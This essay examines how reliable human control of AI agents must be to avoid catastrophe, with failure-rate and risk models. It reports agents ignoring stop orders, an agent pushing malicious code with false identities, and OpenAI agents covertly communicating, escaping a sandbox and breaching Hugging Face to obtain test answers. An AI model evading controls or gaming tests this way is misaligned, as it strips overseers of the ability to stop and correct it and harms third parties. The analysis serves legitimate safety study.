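# How reliable control of advanced AI must be to prevent catastrophe

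## What control means and which failures are high-impact

Control of an AI system is people's ability to prevent, stop or correct its actions in time to matter. The reliability of control became a practical concern as developers moved from chatbots to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by using tools, running code and acting on websites with little human supervision. People can control many such systems in many situations, but nobody controls them perfectly. How much imperfection is tolerable depends mostly on how much harm a failure would cause.

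Whether a safeguard that works 999 times in 1,000 is good enough depends on how large the harm from a failure could be, whether people could recover from it, and how often the safeguard has to work. For a spam filter, that rate is excellent. According to *Gmail*, Google's page on the security of its email service, the service blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam messages every minute. Some bad messages still get through, but usually the recipient is only briefly annoyed and deletes them. If the mechanism for stopping an AI system that could disable a power grid or help to release a pathogen were equally reliable, one failure in 1,000 may be enough to do irreversible harm.

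### Control, alignment and capability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines control in its glossary as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it when it acts in unwanted ways. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on military AI in Eurasia Review, adds a time limit. It says accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside a system's authorised scope "within the time the mission requires". Someone has to notice the problem, decide what to do, send the order and confirm that it took effect, all before the harm is done. Where machines act faster than people, the only control left is a limit that people set beforehand and that the system cannot rewrite. This standard doesn't depend on the system's intentions,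 so a stop order that fails because of a software fault still counts as a failure of control.

Alignment concerns what a system aims at. The glossary describes it as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where capabilities are what a system can do and how competently. A system can easily have either alignment or control without the other. One that shares its operators' aims could have no working off switch, so they could not shut it down if it made a mistake. One with bad aims could run on an isolated machine where a person reads every output before releasing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an extreme loss of control would need enough capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it that way, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. Alignment research tries to remove the propensity, while control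 limits the opportunity and has to work even when alignment has failed. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes the two as separate strands of safety research, with an old disagreement between them over what it means to keep a system under human control.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, tested whether the gap between alignment and control shows up in practice. They argue that a system can be well behaved on average and still not yield when someone with authority tells it to stop. They wrote 900 tasks for agents, each pairing an objective with a control condition, such as a restriction or stop signal, and a behaviour the agent should not complete. They ran the tasks on OpenClaw, a platform for tool-using agents, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the underlying model. The agent kept pursuing the forbidden behaviour in 63% of tasks.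 Two sets of add-on safeguards reduced that to 58% and 59%. Often the agent acknowledged the restriction in its text but kept working towards the prohibited goal.

The 63% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use because the researchers selected for high-risk cases and generated the tasks with jailbreak techniques, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. Their measure also counts agents that give harmful advice together with agents that ignore a stop order. The experiment does support the distinction between cautious language and control, since a model with safety training can produce all the right warnings and still carry on after an order to stop.

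### Four ways to obey an order

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of a self-driving car to distinguish four types of control. In the first three, a passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger is probably looking for a toilet and pulls in at the first rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger gives no order, and the car stops at the gym because it predicts that a workout would benefit them.

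The car's judgement gradually replaces the passenger's as control moves from explicit to delegated. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, accepts that under delegated control the AI is in control. He thinks explicit control is also unsafe, because people give ambiguous, contradictory and sometimes malicious orders. He concludes that no option provides both control and safety.

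That conclusion seems too quick, because the four types describe how a system interprets an order, not whether it obeys. A passenger who finds herself outside the gym can tell the car to take her home. If it does, people can still correct the car, however paternalistic it usually is, but they can't if it ignores her and drives on. The reliability of control is how often such a correction works.

Yampolskiy also sorts methods of control into two groups. Capability control limits the harm a system can do, with a restricted environment, a shut-off mechanism or a tripwire that halts the system when it exceeds a set limit. Motivational control means designing the system so that it does not aim at harm even without those restraints, which is close to what most researchers call alignment. He reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure against a superintelligence,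 and thinks developers would probably have to build in motivational control at the design stage. If he is right that the restraints are temporary, evidence that a restraint works applies only up to some level of capability, and someone has to determine that level.

### Partial control and situational control

Complete control does exist, for simple systems. Yampolskiy's example is a static program that plays tic-tac-toe, whose source code a person can verify.

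Control is partial when it covers only some of a system's dangerous actions, or when it covers them with a probability below one, as the spam filter does. Eurasia Review gives a hypothetical example of a gap in coverage. The operator of a military logistics system discovers unreliable data and suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments. The system confirms the order on its main screen, yet an agent that handles part of the work for it goes on rerouting shipments through another service. If the order never reaches the agent because of how engineers connected the parts, whatever the task or circumstances, control is partial but not situational. Li and colleagues also found uneven coverage in their experiment. The add-on safeguards reduced failures in some categories, such as tampering with trusted software components. But when the task was to gather information about internal systems,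 the agent carried on in 93% of cases without the safeguards and in 90% or 91% with them.

Situational control is control that people have demonstrated only under stated conditions, such as a particular environment, task or level of capability. For example, a coding agent might run on a machine with no network connection, where an engineer reads every command and can block it before it runs. If the safeguards catch every dangerous action in this setting, control is situational but not partial. Once somebody connects the machine to the internet, or the agent starts issuing commands faster than the engineer can read them, nobody knows how much of that control is left. Engineers can fix partial control by closing gaps in coverage once they find them, whereas situational control needs either new evidence for the new conditions or a guarantee that the system never leaves the old ones.

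Failure rates depend on the conditions under which agents run. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the model providers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity, to measure the agents' maximum capability. As Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out, 10 in 122 is therefore not a failure rate for commercial products. Likewise, a clean record with the filters on would not show that control holds with them off.

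OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents of their own within the same two weeks. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* stresses that all three cases arose in evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, none in ordinary commercial deployment. This is some reassurance, but less than it was in August, because on October 9 Anthropic reported further unintended actions by its Claude models, with minimal real-world impact. According to Eurasia Review, several of them occurred during regular agentic use. Safeguards can also fail under quite ordinary conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get past them by writing in a language that is uncommon in the model's training data.

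### Grading the failures

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though in the case of the malicious code this was partly because a stranger refused. Whether control failed and how much harm followed are separate questions. Three US agencies, including the standards institute NIST, separated them in voluntary practices published on October 16, 2026, which define a control incident without requiring harm. Eurasia Review reports the definition as significant actions by a highly capable agent that breach the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary.

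Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, derived a scale of harm with three degrees from existing writing on loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate economic damage. They graded these by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun).

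| Degree | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion in economic damage | A coding system wiped a production database despite an instruction to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | In a fictional scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people pull the systems offline |
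| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent harm, which nobody can contain | Human extinction |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were classed as bounded and four as strict. A high-impact failure is a failure of control whose harm is very large and, in the extreme case, irreversible, so it corresponds to the bounded and strict degrees.

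Stix and colleagues do not claim that the boundaries on their scale are exact. They could not measure persistence separately, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes. Their graph therefore cannot represent an event that does little economic damage but cannot be stopped, or one that does ruinous damage within a minute and then ends. Persistence is also not quite the same as irreversibility. They compare interrupting a harm to halting a row of dominoes mid-fall, which leaves the fallen ones down. If a system deletes the only copy of an archive, there is no ongoing harm to interrupt, but nobody can recover the archive.

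Much of the public argument over whether loss of control has already happened depends on which degrees the phrase covers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that he was referring to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a repository for AI models, in July and, by his account, also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel uses a similarly broad definition, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Stix and colleagues reserve the phrase for the bounded and strict degrees. On their scale, the Hugging Face break-in is a deviation unless it caused more than $1.4 billion in damage, though they allow that some deviations may be early warnings of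 something worse.

A scale of events will also miss harm that has no clear beginning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "passive loss of control" for what happens when a society comes to rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that human control erodes. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because its outcomes were too uncertain to estimate.

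### Risk, failure rate and exposure

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Severity depends on the setting as well as on the model. An AI system with access to cloud computing infrastructure may be able to create new computing resources or copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) to another machine. A customer service chatbot lacks those opportunities, even if it runs the same model.

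The probability of harm depends in turn on the failure rate, which is the probability that control fails per unit of use, and the exposure, which is the number of units in which it could fail. A unit may be an action, a run, an hour or a year, and a failure rate means little unless we know the unit. AISI counted 10 runs with unauthorised activity and 19 unauthorised actions. The same events look fairly common per run but would look much rarer per action, because an agent takes many actions in each run. Exposure is easier to forget than the failure rate because it can grow while the safeguard stays the same. If a developer sells the system to ten times as many customers and the failure rate stays constant, control is more likely to fail somewhere.

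Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for all safeguards. Google, for example, backs up its email filter by identifying dangerous links and warning users before they download a suspicious attachment, so a message that gets past the filter has not yet hurt anyone. For a system that could do irreversible harm, the residual risk depends on whether comparable safeguards back up the first one and would work when it fails. Yampolskiy holds that where existential harm is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety", which means that no residual risk is small enough. Anyone who wants to set a limit above zero needs an estimate of the failure rate. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances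 that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

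## When partial or situational control is not enough

Yampolskiy (2020) first argued in *On Controllability of AI* that there is no such thing as partial safety when dealing with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. He repeated the argument nearly word for word in his 2022 journal article. He accepts that people may be able to control some systems in some situations, but he thinks the best anyone can hope for is safer AI, which he considers insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake.

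### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy does not number his premises. The conclusion needs four:

1. Nobody can have total control of a superintelligent system.
2. The harm an AI system can do grows with its capability.
3. At the highest levels of capability, a single failure of control can be final.
4. People will go on using such systems indefinitely, so there is no last occasion on which control could fail.

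If all of these premises hold, control that nearly always works will still fail at some point, and nobody may be left to learn from the failure. The premise of endless use is the least explicit in his text, but he implies it when he defines the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence. Without that premise, people could take a small risk once and then stop.

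"No such thing as partial safety" could mean that humanity can't rely on partial control, or that improving partial control gains nothing. The premises support only the first reading. If the yearly failure rate falls to a tenth of its previous level and stays there, the average wait for the first failure becomes ten times as long, which is worth a great deal to the people alive in the meantime.

The argument also covers less than its conclusion suggests. Yampolskiy analyses what he regards as the likely worst case, a recursively self-improving superintelligence, which uses each gain in capability to redesign itself further. He leaves the average and easy cases to future work. He argues for starting with the hardest case because anyone who solved it could handle the easier ones, because advancing technology will eventually force people to face it, and because they will get only one chance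 at it, though they may have several attempts at the easier problems.

Success at controlling the hardest case would carry over to easier ones, but failure there doesn't show that the easier ones can't be controlled. Even if nobody can guarantee control of a system that rewrites itself, a company may still be able to control a fixed model that does its bookkeeping. Yampolskiy also writes that partial control is probably insufficient "in most cases", a much broader claim that an analysis of the worst case can't establish.

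He defends the focus on the worst case by comparing AI safety with computational complexity and cryptography, but those two fields treat worst cases differently in practice. Programmers use algorithms that would take centuries on the worst possible input because that input rarely occurs. Cryptographers have to plan for the worst case because an attacker will look for it. Which approach is right for AI control depends on whether the system, or somebody using it, is searching for gaps in the safeguards.

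### How well the premises hold

Yampolskiy's case against total control rests partly on the fact that nobody has shown it to be possible. He found no academic publication devoted to whether the control problem is solvable, and he complains that both optimists and pessimists lack proofs. Among the optimists he quotes is a writer named Baumann, who put the chance of successful alignment at 90%, or 80% after taking other people's opinions into account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, said he would feel relaxed about the problem if humanity had 200 years and no penalty for failing. Neither claims anything close to total control, and Baumann's 80% leaves a one-in-five chance of failure.

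The nearest thing to a proof in that collection concerns the "global" control problem of keeping every advanced AI system in the world under control. Even if somebody builds a system and proves it safe, somebody else can alter a copy to remove the safety properties, or independently build an equally capable system without them, and then distribute it so widely that nobody can recall it. This argument seems right, and the concern is practical. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that open-source models, which anyone can download, are generally thought to be three to six months behind the best closed ones, and that users can sometimes remove their guardrails. But the argument is about what other people will do. It doesn't show that the original developer ever lost control, or how much harm the uncontrolled system could do against defenders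 with equally capable systems.

The premise is therefore convincing if it means only that nobody can guarantee a failure rate of exactly zero, which is also true of bridges. Yampolskiy hasn't shown the stronger claim that nobody can make the failure rate very low. The argument can still work with the weaker claim, but then it depends more heavily on the other premises.

Yampolskiy says that the impact of AI, good and bad, is strongly correlated with its capability. That is hard to dispute as a claim about the most a system could do. The actual harm also depends on the setting, so a developer can keep it small by restricting a very capable system's access. But that restriction is itself a form of control, and the more capable the system is, the more harm it could do if the restriction fails.

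Losing control of AI is not the same as extinction, which is final. Yampolskiy himself says that losing control doesn't necessarily mean existential risk, only that people are no longer in charge. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, makes a similar distinction. It counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, but not a future in which AI systems hold political control and leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The probability of final harm is the probability that control fails multiplied by the probability that such a failure leads to final harm. Yampolskiy's argument provides neither number. The second may be close to one for a self-improving superintelligence with hostile goals, but it is evidently far lower for the agents of 2026.

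Whether the exposure ever ends depends on what people decide. A developer can retire a system, and governments can ban a class of systems. If the risky period lasts 20 years, a failure rate that would be far too high over 2,000 years might be low enough to get through it, because risk accumulates only while the exposure continues. Yampolskiy gives little reason to expect a long period, but Cappelen and colleagues give one when they explain why people would find it hard to stop.

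### The normal-technology reply

The best-developed objection comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and argue that keeping control needs no drastic policy intervention. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They reject the view of AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, which is roughly the view Yampolskiy starts from.

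*AI as Normal Technology* argues, in part, that capability need not bring unchecked power. It holds that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence, and that "superintelligence" stops making sense once capability and power are separated. A highly capable system with no accounts, money or authority can't do much. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises the paper as predicting that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing share of people's work will be AI control. If this view is right, Yampolskiy's worst case is too badly defined to set the standard for control.

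Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can limit failures and recover from them. They argue that harm has to arrive by some specific route, such as a cyberattack or a pathogen, and society can build defences along that route whether the attacker is a criminal or a runaway agent. They therefore put resilience, the ability to absorb damage and repair it, ahead of efforts to keep dangerous technology out of everyone's hands. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, summarises another of their claims, that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If so, small failures should come before large ones, and institutions should have time to learn from them. The incidents of 2026 fit this view quite well. Agents misbehaved while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, and a fierce public reaction followed.

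Resilience requires only that we can recover from any single failure, which is less demanding than perfect control. This is a good reply for present systems and for any future in which failures grow gradually, but it has weaknesses.

People don't always decide how much power a system gets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained internet access that OpenAI had not given them. This shows that a capable system can sometimes use its capability to gain power, though what the agents gained was limited, so the incident doesn't refute the distinction between the two.

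Recovery also has to fix more than the last failure. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus objects that people are addressing AI's growing problems "with afterthought, rather than forethought". He sees no guarantee that future models won't do similar things, and expects more such incidents. Patching after the fact is sensible for failures that people survive, but it can't help with a failure that leaves nobody to write the patch.

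Institutions can adapt after an accident, but this is far from automatic. Cappelen and colleagues discuss when an accident would lead humanity to ban research into more powerful AI. Small accidents are likely but probably won't persuade anyone. Large ones are more persuasive but less likely, and the largest would leave too few people to persuade. The AI system must also have clearly caused the accident, and the problem must not seem fixable with a minor adjustment. They point out that cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and that neither toll has led to a general ban. Institutions can adapt without banning anything, but they need people who understand what went wrong. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff who had helped investigate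 the Hugging Face break-in. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The dispute doesn't show that OpenAI ignored the lessons of the break-in, but it is hardly a sign of smooth adaptation.

Yampolskiy and his critics disagree mainly about whether AI failures will keep arriving in order of size, from smaller to larger, with enough time between them to respond. The record so far suggests that they do, but it can only include failures people have survived, so it would look much the same just before a far larger one.

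### Surviving by detecting and disabling dangerous systems

Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity could survive AI for thousands of years. They start from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each "survival story", one of these premises is false. Scientific barriers might prevent extremely powerful systems from appearing, or humanity might ban the research. If such systems do appear, their goals might give them no reason to destroy humanity, which is the alignment story. In the remaining story, oversight, some of these powerful systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people survive because they can reliably detect and disable those systems.

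Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight could stay good enough for long, for several connected reasons.

Cappelen and colleagues call the first of these bottlenecking. Every safeguard depends on something fallible. A human overseer may not notice an attack in progress, a shutdown switch may not work, and the monitoring software may contain a programming mistake. Each of these leaves some risk. That might be tolerable for a short time, but over the thousands of years they consider, small risks accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated. AI systems also become more powerful, and old safeguards may not work on new systems. The required reliability is therefore extremely high and keeps rising, which Cappelen and colleagues call the perfection barrier.

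More capable AI might also help to build better safeguards, but safeguards and dangerous capabilities will probably advance at uneven rates. There would then be periods when a new capability has appeared and no existing safeguard covers it. Even if safety is ahead most of the time, enough of these periods could make destruction likely in the end.

Their last reason is about incentives. Even if developers built quite powerful systems that were perfectly safe, researchers would probably not stop there. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a developer with a perfectly controlled system could often give up a little control in exchange for a lot more power, and that in the long run this temptation could be overwhelming. They think developers have already done this many times, moving from systems with practically no chance of causing serious harm to more powerful ones that they controlled less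 well.

These arguments vary in strength. The bottlenecking argument is weaker than it may seem, because several fallible safeguards in a row can let through much less risk than any one alone. If each of three independent safeguards misses one attack in 100, all three together miss one in a million. This calculation doesn't hold if a single cause can defeat several safeguards at once (a common-cause failure), and a system that understands all three could be such a cause.

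The argument from uneven progress depends on how dangerous each period is. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% in every period, humanity is unlikely to survive several hundred of them. But if people become more careful each time, the chance could shrink fast enough to keep the total risk small. Cappelen and colleagues don't estimate how dangerous the periods would be, so their conclusion that destruction becomes likely is a conjecture about the long run.

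The incentive argument seems the hardest to answer, though not all the pressure is toward faster development. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all called for slower development of increasingly powerful systems. But companies give up little by calling for a slowdown, and each still has a reason to continue if it expects its rivals to.

The time frame also matters. If oversight worked for 50 years and then became unnecessary because researchers had solved alignment or governments had agreed on a ban, it would not be a separate survival story in this taxonomy, even though it could be the reason anyone survived.

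The model that Cappelen and colleagues use to estimate the danger also gives partial control a definite value. They treat the four stories as layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails:

P(destruction) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Here t, c, a and o are the probabilities that the technical barrier, the ban (a "cultural plateau"), alignment and oversight succeed, each given that the layers before it have failed. If all four are 50%, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. With no oversight it would be 12.5%, and with 90% reliable oversight it would be 1.25%. Whatever the other numbers are, halving the chance that oversight fails also halves the chance of destruction, so partial control is useful even against existential risk.

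The inputs are guesses. When Cappelen and colleagues vary them between 10% and 90% for every layer, the estimated risk ranges from about 66% down to one in 10,000. They reject the most optimistic figures and consider a risk of at least 5% hard to avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor think such existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. That is a good reason to doubt any particular figure, but the proportional benefit of better oversight is the same for any inputs.

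### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real example of situational control, because OpenAI's control over its agents held only as long as certain assumptions did. According to the technical report OpenAI published the following month, the company was running routine evaluations to measure how good its models were at cybersecurity tasks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model that the company used only internally.

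OpenAI mainly assumed that the agents would stay isolated in a sandbox, a test environment separate from its internal infrastructure and the public internet. With that barrier in place, it disabled certain other safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could really do. It also assumed that the agents would work alone. According to The Indian Express, they were in separate sandboxes, and evaluators expected each to complete its task independently.

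Both assumptions were wrong. Without being told to, the agents began to communicate with one another, escaped the isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the solutions to the test. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, which may help explain why the agents looked for another way. Perrigo reports that OpenAI's employees did not know about the break-in for several days.

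OpenAI had seen earlier signs of the problem. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, human observers noticed in May that agents were using internal software to communicate, and OpenAI disallowed it. Agents still kept finding ways onto the internet through May and June. In early July their activity led to an outage of the software, which OpenAI rebuilt. But the leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know that the agents had been using the software to communicate or why this mattered. OpenAI therefore had roughly two months to recognise the problem before the break-in.

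The known harm was modest compared with the access the agents had gained. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring* describes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 hostile actions over several days. The agents read sensitive internal files, including source code. But according to Hugging Face, the only customer content they accessed was the challenge solutions, stored in five datasets. They also used an environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, though Hugging Face says they never compromised Modal's own infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the incident the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

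OpenAI first saw the incident mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. More importantly for control, OpenAI claims in its technical report that its product guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement about a hypothetical case. If it is correct, OpenAI had better safeguards around the models it sold than around the more capable one it was testing.

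Engadget reasonably concludes that rogue agents are not about to take over everything, since this happened in a research setting with limited protections. But tests of maximum capability need such settings, so safety during them depends heavily on whichever barrier is left. OpenAI lists among its lessons that controls to prevent, detect and mitigate such activity must be robust and independent of one another.

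The incident gives some support to both sides of the earlier argument. The harm was limited and the people affected could recover, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But their view also relies on companies taking known precautions, and OpenAI had not applied its own production guardrails where it needed them most. The agents were searching for a way around the barrier, which suggests that Yampolskiy's focus on the worst case is appropriate for some agents well below superintelligence, though the incident proves nothing about superintelligence itself.

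### Five ways in which control falls short

Incomplete control can fail for quite different reasons, and the same weakness may be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another.

Partial control leaves some situations uncovered, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm is possible in them. Suppose a shop's refund agent needs a person's approval only for refunds above $100. That gap is acceptable if the shop also limits the total the agent can pay out each day, because the worst possible loss is then a known sum. But if operators of a chemical plant can block every command from an AI system except those to one set of valves, the system can still cause a toxic leak, even though they control nearly all of its actions. Partial control is also less effective against a system that looks for ways around it. Blocking 99% of dangerous actions prevents about 99% of the harm from an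 agent that stumbles into them at random, but it may only delay an agent that keeps trying until something works. Hugging Face's investigators found agents that persisted in this way, changing tactics when their earlier attempts failed.

Control can also fail because conditions change. A parcel-sorting robot that would be dangerous near people is acceptable behind a fence if opening the gate cuts the power. This arrangement's safety depends on one condition, which a simple switch can check and the robot can't alter. In OpenAI's sandbox, by contrast, staff believed that the agents were isolated but had no reliable sign when they no longer were, and the agents could end the isolation themselves.

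A safeguard can stop working because AI systems become more capable, even if their surroundings stay the same. A bank that uses the same fraud-detection model for the same task can keep relying on last year's safeguard if criminals haven't changed too much, but developers can't rely on an old safeguard for a series of ever more capable systems. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, and a safeguard that stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to halt further development. By 2040, developers have built a system that can bypass the 2030 safeguard and destroy humanity, and it does. The safeguard worked at the level of capability it was built for, but its success contributed to the disaster by preventing an accident that might have led to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let every accident happen, because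 an accident would itself do harm and might not lead to a ban.

Intervention can fail because it comes too late. An editor who finds errors that an agent introduced into a company's internal documents a week earlier can restore the old versions, but if an agent shuts down part of a power grid, operators may have only seconds before the failure spreads. Delay is especially dangerous when the harm multiplies. If a malicious program doubles the number of machines it has infected every hour, responders who start ten hours late face about 1,000 times as many infected machines. The delay of several days in the Hugging Face incident did limited damage, partly because the agents were looking for the answers to a test. If they had been looking for patient records, they would have had plenty of time to take them.

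Some harm is irreversible however quickly people respond. If an agent wrongly freezes one customer account in 10,000, the bank can unfreeze those accounts and apologise. But when an agent publishes the weights of a dangerous model, other people will already have copies even if its operators shut it down a second later. The safeguard that prevents publication therefore has to work every time it is needed.

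## From a failure rate to the probability of catastrophe

The more often people rely on a safeguard, the more likely it is to fail at least once. If p is the probability that control fails in one run, control holds in that run with probability 1 − p. It holds in two independent runs with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and in n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case, control fails at least once:

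P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a developer's agents complete ten million runs in a year, and control fails in one run in a million. The developer should expect about ten failures, and the chance of having none is about 0.005%.

| Failure rate per run | Expected failures in ten million runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 10 | 99.995% |
| One in 10 million | 1 | 63% |
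| One in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| One in a billion | 0.01 | 1.0% |

The developer needs a failure rate of about one in a billion per run to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1%, which may or may not be acceptable. If the number of runs grows tenfold, the failure rate has to fall to one in ten billion.

When n × p is well below one, the chance of at least one failure is almost exactly n × p. As n × p rises above one, the chance levels off towards 100%. Cutting the failure rate from one in a million runs to one in 10 million prevents nine failures out of ten, but at least one failure during the year is still more likely than not. Someone who asks only whether anything went wrong could conclude that the work achieved little.

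The formula also assumes that runs fail independently. An average failure rate of one in a million could mean that each run has its own small chance of failure, or that there is one chance in a million of a hidden flaw that makes every run fail. Over ten million runs, the expected number of failures is ten either way. But with separate chances at least one failure is nearly certain, while with the hidden flaw there is only one chance in a million of any failure, and all ten million runs would then fail. Real systems are presumably somewhere in between, since copies of a model have the same weights and many of the same weaknesses. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed n × p however the runs are related, so a developer who can show that n × p is tiny doesn't need to assume independence.

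### From a failure of control to a catastrophe

Most failures of control are not catastrophes. If a monitoring program crashes while an agent is formatting a spreadsheet, control has failed and nothing follows. For a catastrophe to happen, the system must do something dangerous, control must fail to stop it, and nobody must catch or reverse the harm in time:

Expected catastrophes per year = dangerous attempts per year × P(control fails, given an attempt) × P(nobody catches or reverses the harm, given that control fails)

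An attempt here is any course of action that would end in catastrophe if nothing stopped it, whether or not the system intends harm. Safety engineers call the probability that control fails, given an attempt, the "probability of failure on demand".

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are ten million runs a year and one in 100,000 contains a dangerous attempt, which makes 100 attempts a year. If control misses 1% of them, one gets through each year. If people fail to catch or reverse the harm in one such case in 1,000, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.001 a year. That is one catastrophe per ten billion runs, even though control misses one dangerous attempt in 100. How reliable control has to be therefore depends heavily on how rare attempts are and how good recovery is. Given a limit on catastrophes, we can solve the same equation for the reliability that control needs.

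The number of attempts depends on exposure, the system's propensities and capabilities, and how many people try to misuse it. Capability matters because a system can't attempt to release a pathogen of its own design unless it can design one. Whether control fails depends on which actions the safeguards cover, how much time they have to work, and whether the system is more capable than those they were built for. Recovery depends mostly on the kind of harm. For example, an operator can probably restore a deleted database from backups but can't recall model weights once they are published.

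Engineers have broken accidents down in this way for half a century. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two of their methods. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and branches on whether each safety system or operator action succeeds. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of component failures and human errors that could produce it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both. In cybersecurity, the FAIR framework similarly separates the frequency of threats, the vulnerability to them and the size of the loss.

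Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, think these methods need considerable adaptation for AI. Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can identify most failure modes in advance, but language models work in open-ended environments and can fail in ways that hide the error. FAIR and similar frameworks were built for human attackers, whose characteristics are fairly stable. Some simpler models also treat their factors as independent or only weakly correlated. Bayesian networks avoid this mistake by representing how each probability depends on the others, but experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated numbers for them.

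Treating the factors as independent can produce a badly wrong answer. Suppose that 99 attempts in 100 come from ordinary agents, for which control and recovery each fail one time in 1,000. The remaining attempt comes from a far more capable system, for which they each fail half the time. Averaged over all attempts, control and recovery each fail about 0.6% of the time. Multiplying those averages gives one catastrophe in about 28,000 attempts, but the true figure is one in 400, because the capable system causes nearly all the catastrophes. The analyst has to estimate how often recovery fails when control has already failed, and most control failures involve the capable system.

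### Constant and falling hazard rates

The expected number of catastrophes per year can change as models improve and more people use them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call the probability of catastrophe per period the hazard rate. Each year's hazard rate is the probability of a catastrophe that year if none has happened before, so the probability of avoiding catastrophe for several years is the product of (1 − hazard rate) over those years. *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (2023), a review of methods for predicting when an event will occur, gives this general formula. The compounding formula for runs is the special case in which all the hazard rates are equal.

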